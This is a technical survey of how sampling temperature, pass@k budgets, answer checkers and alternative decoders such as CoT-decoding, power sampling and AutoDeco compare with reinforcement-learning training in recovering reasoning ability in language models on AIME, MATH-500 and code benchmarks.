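A problem that a model solves once in 500 tries adds almost nothing to its pass@1. Studies that collect hundreds or thousands of answers per problem can detect such rare successes. In these studies, temperature matters more than most single-answer scores suggest. One of them claims that a model can solve some hard problems only at certain temperatures.

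### How the best temperature moves with the number of tries

This kind of study became common with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and used unit tests to check whether each program gave the right output. The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Success rates varied widely across problems. One of their examples has a success rate of 0.9 and another has 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 39%.

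Chen and colleagues advised tuning temperature separately for each number of tries, k, because the best value rose from 0.2 for one try to 0.8 for 100. Skipping this tuning can lower scores considerably. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) reports that the prompt and temperature with the best pass@1 for Codex did about 43 points worse at pass@100, though part of that gap may come from the prompt. A high temperature can also reduce performance when a model gets many tries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that T = 0.8 already hurt the pass@100 of a model with 2.7 billion parameters.

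Orly and colleagues provide much more data on newer models. The table shows the temperature with the highest pass@k on two of their tests, LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) and MATH-500 (500 competition math problems).

| Model and test | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, LiveCodeBench | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
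| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, LiveCodeBench | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The best temperature rises in most rows but hardly changes in three. This fits the mathematics, under which it can rise only if problems respond differently to temperature. Temperature can have a large effect. On LiveCodeBench, Mistral-7B's pass@1 falls from 18.6% at T = 0.3 to 14.3% at T = 1, while its pass@512 rises from 66.0% to 89.1%. These percentages exclude problems that the model solved less than once in 1,000 tries at its best temperature, so they are higher than scores on the full test would be.

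### Pooling the temperatures

Wu and colleagues studied which problems a model can solve when its samples from all temperatures are counted together. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1. Each model answered every question once at T = 0 and 1,024 times at each of the other twelve settings. The questions were 30 problems each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, and 200 from Hi-ToM, whose stories test whether a model can track what characters believe about each other's beliefs.

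Average accuracy was almost the same at every temperature, as Renze and Guven had found. But the hard problems that got at least one correct answer differed between temperatures. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 1,024 samples at T = 0.6, followed by the percentage solved by at least one sample at any temperature.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
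|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 / 66.7 | 73.3 / 80.0 | 97.0 / 97.8 | 32.6 / 40.0 | 93.0 / 95.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 / 73.3 | 66.7 / 76.7 | 95.5 / 98.5 | 36.0 / 40.0 | 83.0 / 92.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 / 50.0 | 43.3 / 50.0 | 92.5 / 95.5 | 29.7 / 35.4 | 37.0 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0 / 36.7 | 23.3 / 30.0 | 88.1 / 94.0 | 25.7 / 31.4 | 71.5 / 82.5 |

The average gain is 7.3 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that sampling at one temperature explores only part of what a model can do. The Hi-ToM results are weak evidence for this, because the smallest model did far better than the next larger one, and Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models sometimes pass that test for spurious reasons. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6 points.

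A more serious problem is that the pool contains twelve times as many samples as the baseline. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each try, whatever the temperature. It has a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 tries and a 99.8% chance in 12,289. Pooling would help a great deal here even though temperature has no effect.

As a control, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples per problem at T = 0.7 with Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME. Apart from guesses, the extra samples solved no further problems, and the pool still led by 6.67 points, or two problems out of 30. The pool had led the T = 0.6 baseline by four problems, so using T = 0.7 instead removes half of that lead, even with only 1,024 samples.

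The control is the best evidence that the pool's advantage doesn't come only from having more samples, but it covers only one of the 20 combinations of model and test, at one temperature.

### Lucky answers

Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing often succeeds when many guesses are allowed. With 1,024 random guesses per problem, someone would find the right answer 64% of the time, which is higher than Qwen3-4B's 60.0% on the 2025 AIME. With 12,289 guesses per problem, they would almost certainly find every answer.

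Wu and colleagues dealt with this by checking the reasoning. When a model had 32 or fewer correct answers among 1,024 samples on an AIME problem, they used GPT-5 to compare the written reasoning with several human solutions, and they excluded answers without a valid argument from their AIME scores.

The check makes the AIME results far more credible, but it isn't perfect. Under pass@k, a single wrongly accepted answer makes a problem count as solved. If a problem gets twelve lucky answers and GPT-5 wrongly accepts 5% of such answers, it has a 46% chance of accepting at least one. GPT-5 rejected all the newly correct answers in the large control, which suggests its real error rate was lower. The threshold of 32 is also a little generous, since a model's guesses aren't uniform and a plausible-looking number may be right much more often than once in 1,000.

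Using GPT-5 does not remove the effect of chance. A model may have the same small probability of producing a valid solution at two temperatures and happen to produce one at only the first.

### Not observed and impossible

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved one AIME problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. The problem is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. The solution is to notice that sin(5x) must equal k/7 for some whole number k from −7 to 7, and then count the values of x for each k. At T = 0.9, the model's typical attempts listed approximate crossing points and guessed the total.

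If the true success rates at the two temperatures are equal, each of the two successes is equally likely to fall in either batch. Both would then fall in the T = 0.7 batch a quarter of the time, and in the same batch half the time. A split of two to nothing is therefore very weak evidence of a difference. Reaching the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test would take a split of six to nothing, or twelve to nothing after a standard correction for comparing all 66 pairs of the twelve temperatures.

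Wu and colleagues mention setting up the equation with k/7 only in the two successful attempts, so the absence of that step from all 1,024 attempts at T = 0.9 adds little to the fact that none of them succeeded. Its absence would be strong evidence of a real difference if many attempts at T = 0.7 had included the step and most had then miscounted.

A count of zero puts an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is s, the chance of no successes in N independent samples is (1 − s)^N. This chance is 0.05 when s is about 3/N, so after N failures we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N. For 1,024 samples, the limit is about 1 in 340. The two successes at T = 0.7 are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 140. These ranges overlap, so the true rate could be higher at T = 0.9 than at T = 0.7.

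Problems can also seem solvable only at certain temperatures when each has the same success rate at every temperature, and this can produce the whole pattern. If a problem has a success rate of 1 in 1,024 at all twelve positive temperatures, each batch has a 37% chance of containing no success. On average, the problem would look unsolvable at four or five temperatures and solvable at the rest.

The large control doesn't settle the example because it used T = 0.7, where the model had already solved the problem. A large batch at T = 0.9 is still needed. About 15,000 samples without a success would show that the success rate at that temperature is less than a tenth of 2 in 1,024.

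The control provides evidence about the two problems that the pool solved and T = 0.7 did not, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many valid solutions the other temperatures produced. The other eleven positive settings supplied 11,264 samples, and the control supplied 13,312. If a sample were equally likely to be valid at every temperature, a single valid solution would fall outside the control 46% of the time, and five valid solutions would all fall outside it only 2% of the time.

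Even a convincing difference between temperatures would be one of degree. Unless truncation rules an answer out, "solvable only at T = 0.7" can only mean that success is much rarer at other temperatures above zero. For example, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B almost always solves another AIME problem within 128 tries at T = 1.1 but needs 256 at T = 0.7. They also found that a few high temperatures were enough to match the full pool, because the model could also solve at higher temperatures whatever it solved at low ones. This doesn't fit the idea that each temperature has its own set of problems that the model can solve only there.

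### A larger test with equal budgets

Orly and colleagues tried to explain why most people still use a single temperature if pooling is as useful as Wu and colleagues claim. Their tests overlap with Wu's on two Qwen3 models and three of the five benchmarks, and they sometimes drew 10,000 or more answers per temperature to hard programming questions. They treated neighbouring temperatures as related, fitting a smooth curve through all the counts. The curve's error bars allow for a small positive success rate where the count was zero, rather than treating the problem as unsolved there. For zero successes in 1,500 samples, the error bar extends to a success rate of about 1 in 800.

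For each question, they found the range of temperatures at which the success rate was at least half its peak. As questions got harder, these ranges shrank, and the ranges for questions of similar difficulty overlapped less. For the hardest groups in MATH-500, the best single temperature fell within this range for between a third and two thirds of the questions, depending on the model. So Wu and colleagues are right that hard problems differ in the temperatures that suit them. But the overlap shrank slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the difficulty, and on Hi-ToM, at least 83% of questions at every level of difficulty had a temperature within their ranges in common.

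They chose half the peak because that is roughly where splitting the tries between temperatures starts to help. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 0.01 at their own best temperature and almost zero at the other's. With 100 tries per problem, splitting them equally between the two temperatures gives each problem 50 tries at its best temperature and a 39% chance of at least one success. Using a temperature in between for all 100 tries gives a 45% chance if both problems have a success rate of 0.006 there. If the rate is only 0.004, the chance falls to 33%, and splitting is better.

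Orly and colleagues compared splitting the sampling budget equally over all temperatures with using the best single temperature, for four models, three tests and four values of k. The single temperature was better in 47 of the 48 cases. At k = 1,024, its lead was at most 9% and usually below 2%. They also calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures and tested it on questions not used to choose it. It did no better than the best single temperature in any of the 48 cases.

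Both comparisons favour the single temperature somewhat. Orly and colleagues chose it using the same questions they scored it on. Their equal split also included temperatures of 2 and above, where some models almost never succeed, while Wu and colleagues went no higher than 1.2. Splitting the tries equally across temperatures remains a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune the temperature, since some of the tries always use one in a useful range.

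These results also don't rule out problems that are practically solvable at only one temperature. Orly and colleagues excluded every question whose fitted success rate peaked below 1 in 1,000, because the counts were too small to fit a curve. They also required each curve to have a single peak, and set it to zero beyond the temperatures near an observed success. The results do show that such problems, if they exist, have little effect on scores at budgets of up to about 1,000 tries. Most of the 7.3 points therefore probably comes from the larger budget and from comparing the pool with an untuned T = 0.6.

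### Matching a model with further training

Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B trained further with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Both models reasoned at length before answering the 2025 AIME problems. Polaris ran at T = 1.4, the temperature its developers recommend, and Qwen3-4B at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, with 128 samples per question.

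At any single temperature, Polaris outperformed Qwen3-4B. Its lead was clear with one try and shrank, but did not disappear, as the number of tries grew. When samples were pooled across temperatures, both models solved 27 of the 30 problems. Qwen3-4B missed problems 14, 15 and 28, and Polaris missed 13, 14 and 15.

The match depends on giving the untrained model an advantage. If Qwen3-4B had 128 samples at each temperature, as the main experiment's design suggests, it had about 1,800 attempts per problem, against 128 for Polaris. Nobody pooled Polaris's answers across temperatures. After 128 failures on problem 13, the 95% upper limit on Polaris's success rate is still above 2%, so it might well solve the problem with more samples. The comparison bears on the wider dispute over what reinforcement learning adds, because it shows that Qwen3-4B could already solve nearly every problem Polaris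 solved, at least rarely. It doesn't show that the two models are equally useful to someone who samples only one answer.

### Fitting the temperature to each problem

*CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) uses the model's own answers to set the temperature. For each problem, the model first generates half its samples at T = 0.8. A reward model, a separate model that scores reasoning, then picks the best quarter of these answers. CarBoN fits a new temperature and a shift in the logits to make those answers as probable as possible. The model generates the other half of its samples with both adjustments, and the reward model helps choose the final answer from all the samples.

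The fitted temperature rose with problem difficulty and with budget size. For all four models tested, it rose at every step through the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Tang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00001 for this, which is far too small, because five data points would fall into perfect order by chance once in 120 times. The pattern is still fairly convincing because all four models show it.

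It is less clear that the higher temperatures help. The fit finds the temperature that best reproduces the high-scoring answers. Those answers are more varied on hard problems, so the fitted temperature rises whether or not the answers are correct. When Tang and colleagues fitted only the temperature, a small Llama model scored 50.6% with 256 samples, compared with 50.8% at a fixed T = 0.8, and a small Qwen model scored 76.6% compared with 76.8%. Each difference is one problem in 500. The gains of about one point appeared only when they also fitted the logit shift.

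Tang and colleagues explain the effect of budget by comparing samples to lottery tickets, since buying 100 tickets is pointless if they all have the same number. This comparison is misleading for pass@k on a single problem because, by Jeong's point about single problems, a low temperature that keeps producing the same wrong answer is a bad choice for one try too. However, CarBoN relies on a reward model that can choose a wrong answer, so the best temperature for its final accuracy could depend on the budget even for one problem.

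### When nobody can pick out the right answer

A user who cannot recognise the correct answer among k samples and picks one at random succeeds only at the pass@1 rate. For the problem that Qwen3-4B solved in 2 of 1,024 samples, a random pick would be right 0.2% of the time.

Chen and colleagues measured the gap between these two extremes with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% when unit tests were used to pick the best of 100. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, gave 44.5%, a gain over one sample about a sixth as large as the gain from using the tests.

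A weak checker can make pass@k too high, and the error tends to grow with k. If none of a model's programs are correct but one in 100 passes the tests, its pass@100 will be 63%. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval and found that pass@1 from sampling fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. Orly and colleagues found that, with 16 or more tries, Qwen3-8B did best on the harder Hi-ToM questions at T = 3, a temperature at which most models write nonsense. Each question has 15 options, and the grader took the first option named in the response as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right at least once in 16 tries 67% of the time. The high temperature may have helped only by making the model's guesses more varied.

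The model's confidence is least useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones on the problems where drawing many samples matters most. Wu and colleagues took low average entropy in the next-token probabilities as a sign of confidence. Correct answers had clearly lower entropy than wrong ones on an easy problem, but not on a problem where only 2 of 1,024 answers were correct.

A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer even when further samples would include the correct one. To save computation, Wu and colleagues stopped sampling a question once at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agreed and all temperatures favoured the same answer. This did not lower scores on AIME or LiveCodeBench, but it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's pooled score on Hi-ToM from 55.0% to 42.0%, because sampling had often stopped at a wrong answer that the model would not have given every time.

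Reward models can choose among answers without being given the solution, but their benefit levels off as the number of samples grows. When Tang and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at T = 0.8, accuracy was 71.0% with 8 samples and 70.8% with 256. The true pass@k cannot fall as k increases, so if the extra samples contained new correct answers, the reward model failed to select them.

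Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 40% share one particular mistake, and the rest are all different. With 100 samples, the model almost certainly produces a correct answer, but the vote usually goes to the mistake, and more samples make that more likely. Raising the success rate from 0.2% to 2% greatly improves pass@100 but doesn't change the result of a vote that another answer wins easily. A temperature chosen for pass@k may therefore be a poor one for voting. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) looks for the best temperature for voting and for picking the highest-scoring sample, without using a set of questions with known answers, which users often lack.

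## Changing the decoder compared with retraining the model

One correct sample out of 500 is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. Developers usually respond by training the model further so that it solves more problems on the first try. Some decoders achieve part of the same improvement with the original weights, which gives a way to test where a capability lies. If the original model matches the retrained one once its decoder changes, the capability may already have been in the original weights. But the new decoder may have supplied some of it, and the comparison is fair only if both models get the same help.

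### A different first token

Wang and Zhou made an early comparison of this kind in 2024. Their method, CoT-decoding (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning), starts one response with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continues each greedily. It then selects the response with the largest average gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, measured over the tokens that state the final answer.

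In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, but every second glass costs 60% of the price. PaLM-2 Large's greedy answer is "$60.00" with no working, and its average gap is 0.03. When the model starts from its tenth choice of opening instead, it works through the problem and reaches the correct total of 64 dollars, with a gap of 0.99.

On GSM8K, CoT-decoding raised the pretrained PaLM-2 Large's score from 34.8% to 63.2%. An instruction-tuned version, whose training included examples of written reasoning, scored 67.8%. CoT-decoding raised the pretrained Mistral-7B's score from 9.9% to 25.1%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 31.2% under greedy decoding. But the pretrained Mistral had ten attempts and the tuned one had one. When both used CoT-decoding, the tuned Mistral scored 38.2%. The gap between the two Mistral models was 21 points under greedy decoding and 13 under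 CoT-decoding, so changing the decoder substituted for only part of the training.

CoT-decoding uses no knowledge of the right answer, unlike a person who tries openings until one works, but its accuracy depends heavily on the rule it uses to select an answer. When Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 whether each of 100 celebrities was born in an even or odd year, greedy decoding scored 57% and CoT-decoding scored 95%. Picking the most probable of the same ten answers that CoT-decoding selects from scored 55%.

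The gains from CoT-decoding shrank on longer tasks. PaLM-2's accuracy at tracking whether a coin was heads or tails rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that once a task needed three or more steps, correct reasoning became hard to find among the responses that started with the most likely first tokens. On GSM8K, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 75.1% with a single answer per question, which was better than CoT-decoding. For school mathematics, the main obstacle was therefore the model's tendency to answer directly when given only the question, and either a prompt or a different decoder could overcome it.

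### Many tries for the base model

A larger dispute is whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, gives a model new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. In this method, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that passed more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing trained models with the models they started from, including Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used pass@k, with k up to 1,024 on the 2024 AIME and up to 128 on most larger tests. They sampled from the trained and starting models at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with the same prompts.

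The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and generally overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 tries (k = 128). The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's results changed during training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems.

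| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubles pass@1 on both tests and hardly changes pass@256 at first. The drop in pass@256 on Omni-MATH becomes clear only with longer training. So these figures support the claim that base models catch up with trained models better than they support the claim that base models overtake them.

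The trained model also solved almost no problems that the base model had not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a set of 51 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

Comparing the base and trained models at the same temperature may be unfair, because training concentrates the probabilities. On one competition test, the trained model's entropy at T = 0.6 was less than half the base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Matching the entropy is a sensible check, though it doesn't find the best temperature for each model at each k.

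Pass@k can also detect real gains. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The trained Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every k they tried.

The difference may come from how reinforcement learning gets its signal. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time. Training on easier problems could still raise the success rate on harder ones, so this isn't a strict limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order of training problems with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model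 can do.

### Valid reasoning and lucky answers

Random guesses often succeed on the AIME when k is large, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They first removed AIME problems that the model could guess without reasoning. They then found valid reasoning from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six.

These are small numbers, and "valid" is hard to define. One response that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about how many of Aimeville's 900 residents own all four kinds of object. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the model reaches the right answer, 73, with a sound method that it carried out incorrectly.

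In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues replied to Yue and colleagues with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K answers has both the right result and valid reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its trained version, for K up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each chain of reasoning three times.

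The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@K, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K at every K on AIME 2024 and 2025. In one answer, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and still reached the correct answer of 480. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

The lead was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition test, where the base model found valid solutions within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers, which differ from the problems used in training.

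The judge could wrongly accept or wrongly reject an answer. As with GPT-5's checks of AIME reasoning, one wrongly accepted answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. Requiring all three verdicts to be favourable reduces this risk, but the judge may make the same mistake each time it reads the same text. Wen and colleagues also told the judge to flag calculation errors and missing steps, which penalises a correct approach that is badly written up, as in the Aimeville case.

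Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers can improve reasoning even though the program never checks the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason validly, and that valid attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Valid attempts earn 0.64 more than this on average and invalid ones 0.16 less, so GRPO makes valid reasoning more common. The proof assumes that some of the samples already reason validly. Wen and colleagues therefore describe training as a shift of existing probability, as Yue and colleagues do, and the two groups mainly disagree about how often the base model reasons validly. Wu and colleagues agree with Wen at a fixed temperature, although they matched a trained model by pooling samples across temperatures.

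### Sampling from sharpened whole answers

A base model that matches a trained one at k = 256 still needs someone to pick the right answer. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* removes that need with a sampler that returns a single answer, using only the base model's probabilities and no checker. The sampler approximates whole-answer sharpening with α = 4.

To avoid the sum over every possible answer that exact sharpening requires, Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that only compares two texts at a time:

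1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at T = 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The sampler replaces the old version with the new one with probability A, given below.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The acceptance probability is

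A = min{1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old | new)/q(new | old)},

where p is the base model's probability for a text and q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The second factor corrects for the fact that the model proposes some versions more often than others.

In the earlier example, five answers beginning with A have probability 0.12 each and one answer beginning with B has 0.4. If α = 2 and the model rewrites the whole answer at T = 1 each time, the formula reduces to p(new)/p(old). The sampler always accepts a move from an A answer to the B answer, since 0.4 is larger than 0.12, and accepts the reverse move 30% of the time. The probability of ending with the B answer is 40% with no rewrites, 57% after one, 64% after two and 67% after three. It approaches 69%, the exact value under whole-answer sharpening.

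Karan and Du compared their sampler with models trained with GRPO on MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 comes from. Scores are percentages for a single answer.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
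| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen models on MATH-500, power sampling achieves about 86% of the gain from training. But sampling at a low temperature achieves 67% of that gain for one model and 54% for the other, with no extra computation. Power sampling's wins on HumanEval are weaker evidence, because the GRPO models were trained on mathematics and not on programming. Training Phi hardly improved its mathematics and made its programming worse, so outperforming the trained version is not difficult. Karan and Du don't state the temperature at which they sampled the GRPO models.

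The gain from training depends heavily on how researchers run the base model. Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH-500 before training and 74.4% after, a gain of 40 points. Karan and Du's trained version scored almost the same, 74.0%, but their base model reached 62.8% at a low temperature, so the gain was only 11 points. Differences in prompts and answer format probably explain much of the difference between the two gains.

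The sampler generates many extra tokens because each rewrite covers on average half of the text so far. With ten rewrites per block, an answer of T tokens requires generating about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This factor grows with length, from 8.84 for the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens to what would be about 85 at 6,500 tokens. Karan and Du compare the sampler's computation to one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size, but the sampler repeats its extra computation for every answer, whereas training is done once.

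Later samplers are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) works on many candidate texts in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that Karan and Du's sampler wastes computation on positions where the next token is almost certain, so they concentrate the rewrites where the model's entropy is high.

### Harder problems

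All these samplers assume that answers with higher probability under the base model tend to be correct more often, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) states. The assumption doesn't always hold. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) combined eight sampled answers per problem, weighting them either equally or with power weights (α = 4). Power weighting scored 1.8 to 18.5 points lower than equal weighting for all three models on both a competition mathematics test and a physics test. On a programming test, it helped two models and hurt one.

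Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's sampler on newer models and harder problems. On MATH-500, the sampler beat ordinary sampling at T = 0.6 by 2 to 4 points for three base models, 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO. On the AIME, it brought no consistent gain.

| Model and exam | Greedy | Sampling, T = 0.6 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
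| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

The algorithm may have caused part of the failure. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, and nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition. Ten rewrites per block may be too few to bring such long texts close to the sharpened distribution. A more exact search could improve the answers, or it could make them worse, as in translation, where exact search found empty outputs that beam search had missed.

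### A decoder inside the network

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoDeco, which adds two small networks to a trained language model to choose its decoding settings. At each token, one network predicts a temperature from the model's internal state, and the other predicts a top-p value from that state and the temperature. The original weights stay frozen, and the added networks slow generation by 1% to 2%.

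Nobody knows the ideal temperature for each token, so Wang and colleagues trained the additions to make the tokens of sampled mathematics solutions as probable as possible. Top-p normally cuts tokens off abruptly at a threshold, which gives no signal during training about which way to move the threshold. During training they therefore gradually reduced the weight of tokens beyond the threshold instead of removing them. A token whose cumulative probability exceeds the threshold by 0.1 keeps about 5% of its weight.

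For each of five models, AutoDeco's average score on four mathematics tests was 0.1 to 2.7 points above the better of greedy decoding and sampling at T = 1. On four tests of other skills, the gain was 0.3 to 1.6 points. For two of the models, Wang and colleagues also searched for the best fixed temperature and top-p on the test questions, and AutoDeco did about as well as the settings they found. Its main benefit may therefore be finding good settings without such a search.

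AutoDeco makes the boundary between model and decoder harder to draw. Harding and Sharadin treat the logits as the model's output and the temperature as a background condition. But the AutoDeco network could divide the logits by its predicted temperature before returning them, and on their view the same adjustment would then be part of the model. The prompt can also change the predicted temperature, which fell by 0.11 on average when Wang and colleagues asked for output with low diversity.

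AutoDeco's effect is limited, however, because temperature and top-p never change which token is most probable. After any given text, greedy decoding therefore picks the same next token with or without AutoDeco's additions.

### Which choices training changes

Reinforcement learning changes the most probable token, but not often. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B and its GRPO-trained version together on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

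At each of these positions, the decoder both stops sampling and uses the trained model's choice of token. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's most probable token instead, after the same opening word. This gave 14.7%, so training had done more than make the base model choose the tokens to which it already gave the highest probability.

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with that word and gave it no other help, it scored 13.2%, which recovered about a third of the gain from training. This closely resembles Wang and Zhou's result. Rules that inserted "Wait", another word the trained model uses often, at fixed kinds of position cut the score to 4.5%.

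One reading of the evidence is that training only moves probability that was already there. This is always true in a weak sense, because softmax gives every answer some probability. A more useful version is that the base model finds the same solutions within a realistic number of tries. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this version: at k = 256, the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, both at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. However, they graded only final answers, and 256 random guesses would include the correct answer to an AIME problem 23% of the time, so Wen and colleagues' objection applies here too.

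On the other reading, the decoder supplies part of the ability. Pass@256 depends on a checker that can contribute up to eight bits per problem, enough to single out one answer in 256. Karan and Du's sampler uses no checker. If UNIFORM, the model that picks tokens at random, replaced the base model, all texts of the same length would be equally probable and the output would stay random. The sampler therefore adds computation, by writing many drafts and comparing them, but no mathematical knowledge. This computation is useful because, as Tomihari and Sato show, the ideal choice of the next token depends on all the ways the text could continue, and one ordinary pass through the model doesn't provide that information.

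For MATH-500, the first reading is better. Running the base model at a low temperature removes much of the trained model's advantage, and the base model's own probabilities account for most of what the compute-intensive sampler adds. For the AIME, no decoder that Zhang and colleagues tried on the base model alone came close to the trained model's single-answer accuracy.

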